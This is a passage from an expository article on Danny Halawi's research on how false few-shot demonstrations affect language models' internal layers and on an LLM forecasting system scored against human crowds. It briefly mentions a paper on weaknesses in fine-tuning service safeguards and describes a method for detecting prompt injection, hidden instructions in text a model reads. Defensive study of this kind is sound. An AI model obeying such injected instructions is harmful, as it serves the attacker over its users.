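# Danny Halawi's research on false demonstrations and on forecasting with language models

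## Halawi's work and the ideas needed to follow it

Danny Halawi is a machine learning researcher who studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Halawi's main papers came out of the University of California, Berkeley, and most were written with the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. The papers are about what happens inside a language model when the examples in its prompt are wrong, and how well language models can forecast world events.

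In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found that false examples do their harm in the later stages of a model's computation. The paper appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that came close to the combined judgment of human forecasters. They presented it that year at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. Halawi and six co-authors introduced ForecastBench, a benchmark with a public leaderboard of system and human scores, in *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which appeared at ICLR in 2025. The *Danny Halawi* page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, also lists a 2024 paper on weaknesses in the safeguards of fine-tuning services, which let customers train an existing model further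 on their own data.

Steinhardt was already familiar with both main subjects. ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob* page lists a 2022 paper on forecasting world events with neural networks and a 2023 paper on finding latent knowledge in language models.

### Few-shot prompts

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To get a task done, the user writes a text whose natural continuation is the answer. A prompt for sorting film reviews might give the instruction "Label each review Positive or Negative", then "A joy from start to finish: Positive", then "I walked out after an hour: Negative", and finally "The cast is superb:" with no label. A capable model will give "Positive" a high probability as the next word.

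Each worked example in such a prompt, an input together with its label, is a demonstration, and a prompt with several of them is a few-shot prompt. The demonstrations leave the model itself unchanged. Whatever it picks up from them lasts only as long as they stay in the prompt. In symbols, with an instruction u, demonstrations (x₁, y₁) to (x_k, y_k) and a new input x, the quantity of interest is

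p(y | u, x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x),

the probability of each label y given everything before it. Halawi and colleagues varied k from 0 to 40 for most of their models.

Scoring a model by which label it gives the higher probability can be misleading, because it may favour one label whatever the input. For example, a model might give "Negative" a probability of only 0.2 on a typical review and 0.3 on a scathing one. Its answer for the scathing review would then be "Positive", even though it gave "Negative" a higher probability than usual. Halawi and colleagues therefore used calibrated accuracy, which on a two-label task counts an answer as right when the correct label gets a higher probability than its median across the dataset. The scathing review is counted as right because 0.3 is above 0.2. The method assumes that the two labels are about equally common, and the researchers sampled them so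 that they were.

People put their own mistakes into prompts, though few would fill one with false demonstrations on purpose. These unintended mistakes motivate *Overthinking the Truth*. If an inexperienced programmer gives a code-writing model badly written or insecure code to continue, the continuation is more likely to be bad or insecure too. The model infers what the programmer is trying to build, which is useful, but it also picks up the pattern of errors. Halawi and colleagues wanted to understand this harmful imitation. Because language models often do well on a task with no demonstrations, the researchers conjectured that the right answer is present inside the model even when it outputs the wrong one. Testing this requires examining the model's computation before it finishes.

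### Layers, attention heads and the logit lens

Between the prompt and the probabilities lie the layers, the successive processing stages of the model. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, has 96 of them. At every token the model holds a long list of numbers, its running internal state, and each layer computes an update from that state and adds it on:

h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l).

Here h_l is the state entering layer l, and F_l(h_l) is what that layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the state as a channel through which all the layers communicate. The state is the sum of the token's original representation and everything the layers have added since. Information that an early layer adds stays there until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

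A layer has two kinds of component. One kind, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. The other kind, the attention head, moves information between tokens. For the current token i, a head gives each token j up to and including i a weight A_ij, with the weights summing to one. It extracts a list of numbers v_j from the state at each of those tokens, forms the weighted sum

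r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j,

and adds a transformed version of the result to the state at token i. In the film prompt, a head working at the final colon might put most of its weight on the word "Positive" after the first review and carry that word's information forward, which would make "Positive" likelier as the next word. Had the prompt labelled the first review "Negative", the same head would carry the wrong label forward just as readily.

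Elhage and colleagues stress that the heads within a layer work in parallel, each adding its own contribution to the state. This makes it practical to experiment on single heads. A researcher can remove one head by setting its output to zero, which is called an ablation, then run the model again and measure how the answers change.

To read a provisional answer from the middle of the model, *Overthinking the Truth* relies on the logit lens, a technique that a pseudonymous blogger introduced in 2020. It borrows the model's own last step. After the final layer L, the model converts its state into one score for each token in its vocabulary:

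logits = W_U · LayerNorm(h_L).

LayerNorm is an operation that brings the numbers in the state to a standard scale. W_U is a large table of learned numbers with one row per vocabulary token, around 50,000 rows in the case of GPT-2. The scores that come out, the logits, convert directly into probabilities. The logit lens applies exactly the same step to the state at an earlier layer l:

logits at layer l = W_U · LayerNorm(h_l).

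Because each layer only adds to the running state, this computes the answer the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing. Repeating it at each layer shows how the answer develops, including any layer where it becomes wrong.

An older way to look for an answer inside a network is to train a probe, a small separate classifier that takes the internal state as input and learns to predict the correct label. Halawi and colleagues regard high probe accuracy as a low bar, especially on easy tasks. The internal state has so many dimensions that a classifier can often find some combination of them that predicts the label, even if the model never uses that combination. The logit lens isn't trained, so it can't search for such a combination. If it produces the right answer at layer 16, the state at that layer already holds the answer in the form that the model's final step converts into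 words. Success with the lens therefore implies that a probe would succeed too, but the converse doesn't hold.

Halawi co-authored a paper that measured the drawbacks of this strictness. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often just the last word of the input. The lens also tended to favour some words over others, compared with the model's final output. These problems arise partly because a model can represent the same feature differently at different layers, while W_U fits only the form used at the end.

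Their remedy, the tuned lens, translates the state h_l into A_l h_l + b_l before applying the ordinary logit lens. Each layer has its own learned matrix A_l and vector b_l. Belrose and colleagues trained these translators to match the model's final output, without using the correct answers, so training did not reward a translator for learning the task itself.

A poor logit lens reading at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is absent, because it may be there in a form the lens can't decode. A good reading in the middle of the model is much stronger evidence that the answer is present, and the central claim about false demonstrations depends on good readings. The lens's bias towards certain words should also matter less, since calibrated accuracy compares each label only with its own typical probability.

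### Judgmental forecasting and the crowd

In his forecasting research, Halawi treats the language model as a whole and measures only how good its probabilities are. He and his colleagues distinguish statistical from judgmental forecasting. Statistical forecasting fits a mathematical model to a long series of past data, and works best when data are plentiful and conditions are stable. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives the weather as an example. When no such series exists, people use judgmental forecasting, combining history, knowledge of the subject, rough estimates and intuition to arrive at a probability.

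A typical question in the 2024 study was whether Starship, SpaceX's large rocket, would lift off before May 1, 2023. The question opened on April 17. Its resolution criteria, the rules for settling the answer, required the rocket to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power by the end of April 30, Eastern time. Starship did so on April 20, and the question resolved Yes. Until then, anyone could submit a probability and revise it as news came in.

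Governments rely on economic and geopolitical forecasts, and companies use them when hiring and investing. Human forecasting is expensive and often slow, and most forecasts come with little or no explanation. A language model can process text quickly, has been trained on text about nearly every subject, and can write out reasons that a person can check, although Halawi and colleagues claim only that these reasons help people partially understand a forecast. Their stated aim in automating forecasting is to help inform institutions' decisions.

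Their yardstick is the crowd forecast, the combined forecast of all participants on a forecasting platform. Platforms combine forecasts in different ways:

- Metaculus takes a weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on either side. A person's t-th forecast on a question gets the weight e^√t, so a ninth forecast counts about seven times as much as a first.
- Good Judgment Open averages the most recent 40% of each person's forecasts.
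- INFER starts from a plain average and later shifts weight, for instance towards people with better records.
- Manifold and Polymarket are prediction markets, where participants bet on outcomes and the market price serves as the probability.

A crowd of this kind is hard to beat. Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which the combined forecast of all participants consistently beat that of the best 5, 10 or up to 30, chosen on past scores. Coming close to the crowd's accuracy is therefore harder than coming close to a typical forecaster's.

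### The Brier score

To compare a system with a crowd, Halawi and colleagues use the Brier score. For a question with a yes-or-no outcome it is

(f − o)²,

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is the mark of a forecaster with no skill. The score for a whole test is an average over its questions.

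The square is there for a reason. Suppose the true probability of an event is p. The score that a forecast f can expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the term (f − p)², which is smallest when f equals p, so honesty is the best strategy. If the true probability is 0.7, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21. Inflating the forecast to 0.9 raises the expected score to 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 0.5.

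Scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome would discourage honest forecasts. If the true probability were 0.7, an honest forecast would have an expected penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 would have an expected penalty of only 0.30. Forecasters would learn to claim certainty whenever they thought an event more likely than not, and their probabilities would be of little use for planning.

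The other term, p(1 − p), measures how unpredictable the question is, which the forecaster can't control. A commenter on the LessWrong post *ai forecasting bots incoming* illustrated this with betting markets on coin flips and on rolls of a twenty-sided die. A perfect forecaster of fair coin flips scores 0.25. A perfect forecaster of whether the die will land on one particular number scores 0.0475, without showing any more insight. Brier scores from different sets of questions can't be compared, so a system's score means little unless it is compared with the crowd's score on the same questions.

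## What false demonstrations do inside a language model

Halawi and colleagues tested whether the right answer is present inside a model that outputs a wrong one. They gave models the same questions after true and after false demonstrations, then compared the results layer by layer. They used 14 text classification datasets, with tasks that include judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting hate speech, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting articles by topic. In a toy dataset called Unnatural, the task is to classify a word such as "onions" or "hockey" as a plant or vegetable, a sport, or an animal.

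The 11 models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, four sizes of Pythia, Llama 2 7B, and versions of the first three that were trained further to follow instructions. The largest has 20 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. All of them are weak by the standards of 2026.

Most of the false demonstrations had permuted labels, so each class consistently carried the label of another. In the toy task, every vegetable might be labelled "sport", every sport "animal" and every animal "plant/vegetable". For each model and dataset, the researchers drew 1,000 prompts, each with its own demonstrations and permutation. They scored the answers by calibrated accuracy, which corrects for a model's bias towards one label. With more than two labels, the correct label's probability has to exceed a threshold above its median across the dataset. On a four-label task, for example, it has to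 fall in the top quarter of its values.

With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with permuted labels than with true ones. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower when half the labels were permuted. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the permuted label about twice as often after 40 false demonstrations as after none, so it was copying the prompt's pattern of errors and not merely making random errors.

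### The critical layer

The logit lens shows where false demonstrations begin to reduce accuracy. In the early layers, accuracy is about the same with true and false demonstrations. It then diverges sharply, continuing to rise with true demonstrations and falling with false ones. Halawi and colleagues define the critical layer as the one where this gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J it lies between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Llama 2 7B it lies between layers 13 and 17, and in Pythia-6.9B at layer 9.

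Because accuracy with false demonstrations falls after the critical layer, an answer read from the middle of the model can be more accurate than the final one. The researchers call this overthinking. They measured it by removing all layers after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT-2 XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX. They also tried removing only the attention heads, or only the MLPs, from those late layers. The table gives average calibrated accuracy in per cent.

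| Model | Demonstrations | Full model | Late layers removed | Only late heads removed | Only late MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | true | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-J | permuted | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | true | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | permuted | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-NeoX | true | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | permuted | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

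In GPT-J, removing the late layers raises accuracy by about 10 points after false demonstrations and lowers it by 1.5 points after true ones, so the gap between the two shrinks from 28 points to 16. Given how many labels each dataset has, random guessing would score about 37% on average. After false demonstrations, the full GPT-J does no better than guessing, while its first 16 layers do about 11 points better than guessing.

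GPT-NeoX gains only 0.9 points, which is not a clear gain because each figure has a standard error of about 1.5. GPT-2 XL falls in between. The paper reports overthinking in all 11 models and finds no sign that model size or instruction training affects it, but the amount varies. Across 16 datasets, including two toy tasks, stopping early beat the full model on all 16 for Llama 2 and on 11 for Pythia-12B. A useful stopping point also has to be found for each model. It was layer 5 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 19 of 32 in Llama 2.

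Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two sizes of GPT-Neo, models on which the logit lens works poorly. On a three-label task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with false demonstrations peaked at 40 to 45% in an early layer and then fell to the level of guessing, which is 33%. So overthinking doesn't depend on reading the layers with the logit lens, although the peak was only modestly above guessing.

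They also tried to use the idea to detect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads. They recorded how Pythia-12B's provisional answer changed from layer to layer on ordinary prompts, then flagged prompts where it changed unusually. This separated attacks from normal prompts almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. An existing method that uses only the middle layer's internal state did about as well on most tasks and clearly better on two.

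### False induction heads

In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads helps as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing only the late MLPs does almost nothing. This suggests that the heads cause the harm. Halawi and colleagues suggest that information about whether a demonstration is correct forms only around the critical layer, so only later heads can retrieve it from the earlier demonstrations.

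They began their search for the heads responsible with induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines by how they copy. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, then at the next A the head attends to B and makes B more likely to come next. A false induction head does something similar with classes. At the end of a prompt about "beet", it attends to the labels that followed "tomato" and "garlic" and makes those labels more likely, even if they are false.

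The prefix-matching score measures the attention part of this. For a task with m labels it is

PM = Σ (attention to labels of same-class inputs) − 1/(m − 1) · Σ (attention to labels of other-class inputs).

Suppose a toy prompt has six demonstrations, two from each of three classes, and the new input is "beet". A head that puts a weight of 0.25 on each of the two labels after vegetables, and 0.025 on each of the other four, scores 0.5 − ½ × 0.1 = 0.45. A head that puts 0.1 on every label, regardless of class, scores 0.2 − ½ × 0.4 = 0.

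Scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layer. This is only a correlation, so the researchers tested for a cause by removing heads. They took the five GPT-J heads with the highest scores, about 1% of the total, and set their outputs to zero. Averaged over the 14 datasets, this cut the gap between true and false demonstrations by 38.9% and lowered accuracy with true demonstrations by about 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap and sometimes widened it. The researchers had picked the five heads using only the toy task, so their effect on film reviews and news articles is good evidence that their role isn't specific to that task.

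Removing the same heads helped less when the mistakes were more realistic. When only half the demonstrations were false, it cut the gap by 15% on average, and the gap grew on some datasets.

A head could attend to false labels without making the model more likely to output them, so the researchers also applied the logit lens to each head's output. On the toy task, the five heads raised the score of the permuted label by 6.5 more than that of the correct label. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The lens rescales each head's output before converting it to scores, so the 6.5 is better evidence of the direction of the heads' effect than of its size.

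Later studies describe how a head can find the labels of similar inputs. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 and Falcon models in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*. They found that some heads copy information about each demonstration's text onto its label, equally for right and wrong labels. Later heads compare the new input with that information and copy the labels that match. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, describe much the same process in three models, using arbitrary labels. On this account, the heads copy true and false labels in the same way and don't need to detect which are false. It is therefore a little surprising that removing five such heads lowered GPT-J's accuracy so little when the demonstrations were true.

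Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, offer a reason. In 12 models, they compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact summary of the task. Removing function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on few-shot prompts. Removing induction heads while sparing the strongest function vector heads reduced accuracy little more than removing random heads did, at least in models above a billion parameters. If GPT-J works the same way, it can lose a few induction heads and still do the task.

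But they also found that the two kinds of head are easy to mix up, because function vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction behaviour. Earlier studies had credited induction heads with effects that came from heads doing both jobs. The GPT-J experiment didn't separate the two either, so some of its five heads may have been passing on a summary of the falsely labelled task as well as copying labels. The small loss with true demonstrations is some evidence against this.

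Removing the five heads leaves about 60% of the gap, so other parts of the model may contribute. Halawi and colleagues also note that setting a head's output to zero can lower accuracy by itself if the output is normally far from zero, because the later layers then receive a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Halawi and colleagues suggest replacing the output with its average value instead. Yin and Steinhardt did this, though their main findings also held with zeroing.

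### Does the model "know" the right answer?

The GPT-J results support a weaker claim than the conjecture of Halawi and colleagues that the model "knows" the right answer but "says" the wrong one. The model's answers at layer 16 are clearly better than its final ones, so some correct information is present there and later layers override it. But accuracy at that layer is 47.7% with false demonstrations and 64.0% with true ones, so for many questions the logit lens does not recover the right answer there.

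A rival explanation is that the model may learn from the prompt that "Positive" is now the word for bad reviews. Its final answer would then be correct under the demonstrations' labeling.

The researchers tested this on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, by replacing the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Accuracy fell in the late layers with either pair, but the middle layers did better than chance only with the original words. The meaning of the label words therefore matters. If the model were only learning a relabelling, the researchers argue, its layers should behave the same way with either pair.

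The late layers could still be relabelling. A model could first form an answer using the ordinary meanings of the words and then translate it into the labels used in the prompt, which would produce the same accuracy curve.

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, found evidence for this order of events. They ran a model on one question with the labels "true" and "false", and on another with "cat" in place of "true" and "dog" in place of "false". Then they copied the internal state at the last token from the first run into the same layer of the second. Suppose the first run would normally output "true" and the second "dog". If the copied state holds an answer that is not yet tied to a word, the second run should now output "cat".

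In Gemma-7B, copying at layers 1 to 17 mostly changed nothing. At layers 18 to 20, the output switched to "cat" at least 70% of the time in nearly all settings. At later layers it increasingly became "true", so by then the answer had already been put into words. Larger models, up to Llama 3.1 70B, showed similar stages. The labels in these experiments were new words rather than swapped ones, so applying the findings to permuted labels requires a further inference, but they make relabelling in the late layers quite plausible.

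Results from different prompt formats also suggest this. The researchers tried 15 ways of wording the SST-2 task. With false demonstrations, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers in ten of them, all of which used "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad" as labels. The four that lacked this pattern used "Yes" and "No", "True" and "False", or star ratings of 0 and 5. (The remaining format did badly even with true demonstrations.) In the middle of the model, a state that represents a favourable review may already point towards the word "good", but there is no reason for it to point towards "5" until the model has applied the prompt's labelling. If so, the answer may be present in these four formats too, in a form the logit lens cannot read.

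Pure relabelling can't fully explain GPT-J's accuracy either. A model that had fully learned the swapped labels would give the wrong label nearly every time and score far below guessing, but GPT-J scores at about the level of guessing on average. The false labels and the ordinary meaning of the words seem to push its answers in opposite directions, and neither fully determines them. Gao and Gao found a similar split. When labels are meaningful words, the heads they identified carry the influence of the demonstrations, while the influence of word meaning comes from elsewhere in the model.

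Whether relabelling is harmful depends on what the user wants. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, where the intended task is to add one to the true total. Gemma-2 9B got 86% right after 16 demonstrations. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six late heads with those from a run on ordinary sums, the model went back to ordinary addition every time, which made it worse at the intended task. A programmer who pastes in buggy code, however, wants the model to avoid repeating the errors. The demonstrations alone may not show whether the user wants the pattern continued. Removing such heads is therefore useful for studying imitation but would be risky as a general repair.

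Late layers can also reduce accuracy when the demonstrations are true. Halawi and colleagues report that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets, and suggest that this is because the models were trained to predict text, which doesn't quite match the classification task. The averages in the table show little improvement, changing by half a point or less in GPT-2 XL and GPT-NeoX.

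Cho and colleagues give a stronger case, using Llama 3 70B with four demonstrations. The full model scored 66%, while a simple classifier trained on the internal state at layer 34 of 80 scored 84%. Applying the model's own final step at layer 34, as the logit lens does, gave only 49%. The information was already there at layer 34, but in a form the final step couldn't yet use. Some later processing is needed to turn it into an answer, so stopping the model early doesn't always improve accuracy.

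### Conflicting demonstrations and newer models

In all the classification tasks above, models can draw on what they learned in training. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tests models on tasks where they can't, such as working out which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for. Falsifying a single demonstration lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters by 16 points on average and by as much as 58, even though most of the demonstrations were true. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the wrong answer followed the false demonstration 81% of the time.

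Probes found both the true and the false rule in the early and middle layers, while the logit lens showed confidence in either rule only in the late layers. That fits a model that decides between competing answers late. But some early and middle heads also did harm by giving too much weight to particular positions in the prompt. Removing a few of them improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, and removing late heads that the false demonstration easily influenced improved it by up to 10%. In Qwen3-4B, neither gain exceeded 2%. The claim that harmful imitation appears only late in the computation may therefore hold only for tasks the model can already do.

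Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found a more extreme override in Llama 3.2 1B. After eight demonstrations that were all labelled "cat", the logit lens gave "dog" for descriptions of dogs almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, and 0% by layer 14. Liu scored only questions whose answer was "dog", so a lens biased towards "dog" at layers 9 to 11, whatever the input, would also score almost 100% there. Calibrated accuracy is meant to remove this kind of bias.

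Liu's experiments on Pythia-1B also show that the effect of removing heads depends heavily on the method. Zeroing the two heads that pushed hardest towards the wrong label didn't help, and it made answers worse on normal prompts. Replacing the outputs of four heads with their outputs from a normal prompt closed 88% of the gap. Liu also used a mixture of nonsense labels, so there was no single false label to copy. Models still put 42 to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words and almost none on the right answer. False induction heads, which copy the label of a similar example, can't fully explain this result.

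No published study appears to have tested for overthinking or false induction heads in a frontier model. Such tests require access to a model's internal states, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Size could well change the result. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which models the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could eventually adopt swapped labels, while smaller ones could not. A current model might follow permuted labels much more completely than GPT-J did, or it might treat them as errors and ignore them. It isn't possible to tell which from the experiments on small models.

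## A system that forecasts nearly as well as the crowd

Language models of 2023 forecast poorly on their own. Halawi and colleagues tested 14 of them, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, on 914 yes-or-no questions with background and resolution criteria but no news. Most had Brier scores close to the no-skill mark of 0.25, or worse. The best, GPT-4-1106-Preview, scored 0.208, compared with 0.149 for the crowd. Someone who always answered with the share of questions that resolve Yes on each question's platform would have scored 0.22, only slightly worse than the best model.

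The researchers then built a system that gives such models recent news, a structured prompt and extra training. It scored 0.179, about halfway between the best unaided model and the crowd.

### The questions and the simulated dates

The researchers collected 50,343 questions from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open, INFER, Manifold and Polymarket. Many were vague, personal or of interest to very few people. The researchers had GPT-3.5 flag these, giving it "Will I finish my homework tonight?" as an example, then checked by hand and dropped questions that had attracted few forecasts or little trading. That left 5,516 yes-or-no questions, of which 3,762 were for training, 840 for choosing the system's settings (the validation set) and 914 for the final test. Every test question opened after June 1, 2023, and every training and validation question had resolved by then. The researchers discarded any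 question that opened before that date and resolved after it.

The study was a backtest on questions that had already resolved, so the system must not already know the answers. According to OpenAI, the training data of the models in the system ended in April 2023 or earlier. But companies keep adjusting models after that stage, which could introduce newer facts. Halawi and colleagues therefore asked the models about 20 major events from June to September 2023. Every time, the models either said they didn't know or made something up. GPT-4-1106-Preview did answer all 20 questions about events from the winter before its cut-off, so the failures on later events weren't just a reluctance to answer.

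The test covered only twenty famous events, but it showed no sign of a problem. (An appendix to the published paper gives this model's cut-off as December 2023, which would overlap with the test questions. This must be an error, because OpenAI released the model in November.) Answers can also leak in through the news search or the choice of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) examines this dataset and three others and treats such leakage as a practical concern.

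For each question the researchers simulated forecasts on up to five dates. The k-th date is

d_k = d_open + (d_close − d_open − 1)^(k/5), for k = 1 to 5.

For a question open for 70 days, the dates fall about 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69 days after opening. They cluster near the start because people are most active on a question then. At each date, the system could use only articles published up to that point, and the researchers compared its forecast with the crowd's on the same date. They averaged the scores over the dates of each question, then over questions.

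These dates depend on when a question is due to close, not on when it resolved. Spacing them up to the resolution would have given every question five dates, but it would also have given away answers. A question of the form "Will this happen by the end of April?" can resolve early only if the thing happens. If the researchers had spread the Starship question's dates over the three days before the launch, all of them would have fallen well before the deadline. If the rocket had not launched, the dates would have run to the end of the month. A model trained on such data could learn that an early last date means Yes. The researchers instead kept the fixed schedule and dropped any date after the resolution, which left 86% of the dates.

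When choosing the system's settings, they used a single date halfway between a question's opening and its resolution instead of following this rule. This may have influenced which settings they picked, but the final test used the fixed schedule.

### One question from search to forecast

In November 2023, Polymarket had a question on whether Kevin McCarthy, who had recently lost the speakership, would resign from the US House of Representatives by November 30. Halawi and colleagues published one of the system's responses to this question, from the last simulated date.

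The system starts by having GPT-4 write search queries in response to two prompts. With one, GPT-4 writes queries directly from the question, and with the other, it first breaks the question into sub-questions. For an election, the direct prompt leads to searches for polls, and the sub-questions add topics such as campaign finances and the economy. The system sends all the queries, plus the question itself, to two news services, Google News and NewsCatcher, and takes the top ten articles for each query from each service.

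Many of these articles are irrelevant. GPT-3.5 reads the title and first 250 words of each and rates its relevance from 1 to 6, and the system discards anything rated 3 or lower. Reading only the opening saves about 70% of the cost. The researchers checked this shortcut on 169 articles against GPT-4's ratings of the full texts. The filter caught 73% of the relevant articles, and 65% of the articles it let through were relevant. They call these rates high, but the filter missed about a quarter of the relevant articles here, and about a third of those it kept were irrelevant.

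GPT-3.5, instructed to keep any detail that bears on the question, then summarizes each remaining article in at most 100 words. The 15 most relevant summaries go into the reasoning prompt. For the McCarthy question, the system found articles published on November 30 itself stating that he had made no official announcement.

The researchers wrote 15 reasoning prompts and kept the three that worked best. The top one has the model do the following in order:

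1. Restate the question and expand on it.
2. Give reasons why the answer might be No, and rate the strength of each.
3. Do the same for Yes.
4. Weigh these reasons and give a first probability.
5. Check whether that probability is too confident or not confident enough, taking into account the base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen.
6. Give a final probability.

The model follows these steps in the McCarthy response. It gives strong weight to his being undecided and to the lack of any sign that he would resign imminently, and moderate weight to his hints that he might want to leave. It finds no well-established base rate for such resignations and settles on a probability of 0.20. McCarthy didn't resign by the deadline, so the question resolved No.

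That response is one of six that the system combines. GPT-4-1106-Preview produces three, one with each of the best prompts. An older GPT-4 model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task produces the other three, including the McCarthy response. The fine-tuned model receives the question and the summaries without any reasoning instructions, but it learned the steps in training.

The system combines the six forecasts using an unusual form of trimmed mean. It starts with equal weights, halves the weight of the forecast furthest from the median, and divides the removed weight equally among the other five. For example, if the forecasts are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.45, the plain mean is 0.15. The trimmed mean gives the outlier a weight of 1/12 and each of the others 11/60, which results in 0.12. The choice of method hardly mattered on the validation set, where the trimmed mean scored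 0.1649, the plain mean 0.1656, and the individual forecasts 0.1676 on average.

### Training on forecasts that beat the crowd

Fine-tuning a model to reason about forecasts requires examples of good reasoning, and people have written few of them. Training on the outcomes alone can leave a model badly calibrated, meaning its probabilities don't match how often events happen. Halawi and colleagues therefore had language models write the examples and used the crowd's forecasts to choose which ones to keep.

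For each training question, Halawi and his coauthors varied the articles, the prompt and the model (GPT-4 or Claude 2.1) to get 16 attempts. This produced 73,632 pieces of reasoning, each ending in a probability. They kept a piece only if its probability scored better than the crowd's and lay within 0.15 of it. That left 13,253, or 18%. Because their budget was limited, they trained GPT-4 on only the 6,000 most recent.

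The researchers set the 0.15 limit because they selected the examples after the outcomes were known. Suppose the crowd said 0.60 and the event happened. Every forecast above 0.60 then beats the crowd, and the higher the forecast, the better its score. But if 0.60 was about right, the event had about a 40% chance of not happening, in which case a forecast of 0.01 would have beaten the crowd instead. Selecting only for a better score favours extreme forecasts that were right by luck, and a model trained on them would learn to be overconfident.

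In this example, the limit keeps only forecasts between 0.60 and 0.75. The researchers also averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's before training on it, so the highest possible target is 0.675. No target could be more than 0.075 from the crowd's forecast. In effect, the fine-tuned model learned to use news summaries to estimate the crowd's approximate forecast, shifted slightly toward the actual outcome.

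### Which parts helped

Most of the improvement came from the news. Without the fine-tuned model, the system's score worsened from 0.179 to 0.186. Removing the news as well worsened it to 0.206, almost the same as the best unaided model, so the elaborate reasoning prompts alone improved the score very little. The researchers did not report a test of the fine-tuned model without news, so it isn't clear how much the fine-tuning would help without it.

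The training did make a weaker model useful. The system scored 0.183 when a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 made all the forecasts and 0.182 when a fine-tuned GPT-4 did. Without training or news, versions of GPT-3.5 had scored between 0.237 and 0.274. Halawi and colleagues also noticed that newer models forecast better than older ones without any help, and they expected this to continue. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of tests run by Metaculus and others, reports that bots have since come close to the crowd's accuracy.

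The result was a clear advance for its time. The researchers also measured accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 0.5, to compare their system with earlier ones. Their system scored 71.5%, compared with 77.0% for the crowd. The best earlier system they cite had scored 67.9% on Autocast, a 2022 set of forecasting questions that Steinhardt helped build, compared with 92.8% for the crowd.

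The gap between the system and the crowd varied by platform. On Metaculus, the system scored 0.134 and the crowd 0.104 (lower is better), and on Polymarket the scores were 0.172 and 0.127. On Manifold, where the crowd did much worse than on those two platforms, they were 0.219 and 0.200. The system beat the crowd on INFER, 0.247 to 0.310, but only four test questions came from there. About two-thirds of the test questions came from Polymarket and Manifold.

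A reader of the researchers' forum post asked about the averaging over dates. Metaculus and INFER weight a person's forecast by how long it stands, which would give the later dates more influence. Halawi and colleagues replied that this weighting should slightly narrow the gap between the system and the crowd. Their results suggest it would widen the gap, which was 0.024 on the first three dates and 0.030 over all five, and so was probably larger on the last two.

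Although the system was less accurate than the crowd, combining the two gave a better score than either. An average with four-fifths of the weight on the crowd scored 0.146, compared with 0.149 for the crowd alone. This is possible because the Brier score is a squared error. If the system's forecast f_s has weight w and the crowd's forecast f_c has weight 1 − w, the score of the combination is

(1 − w)·B_c + w·B_s − w(1 − w)·D,

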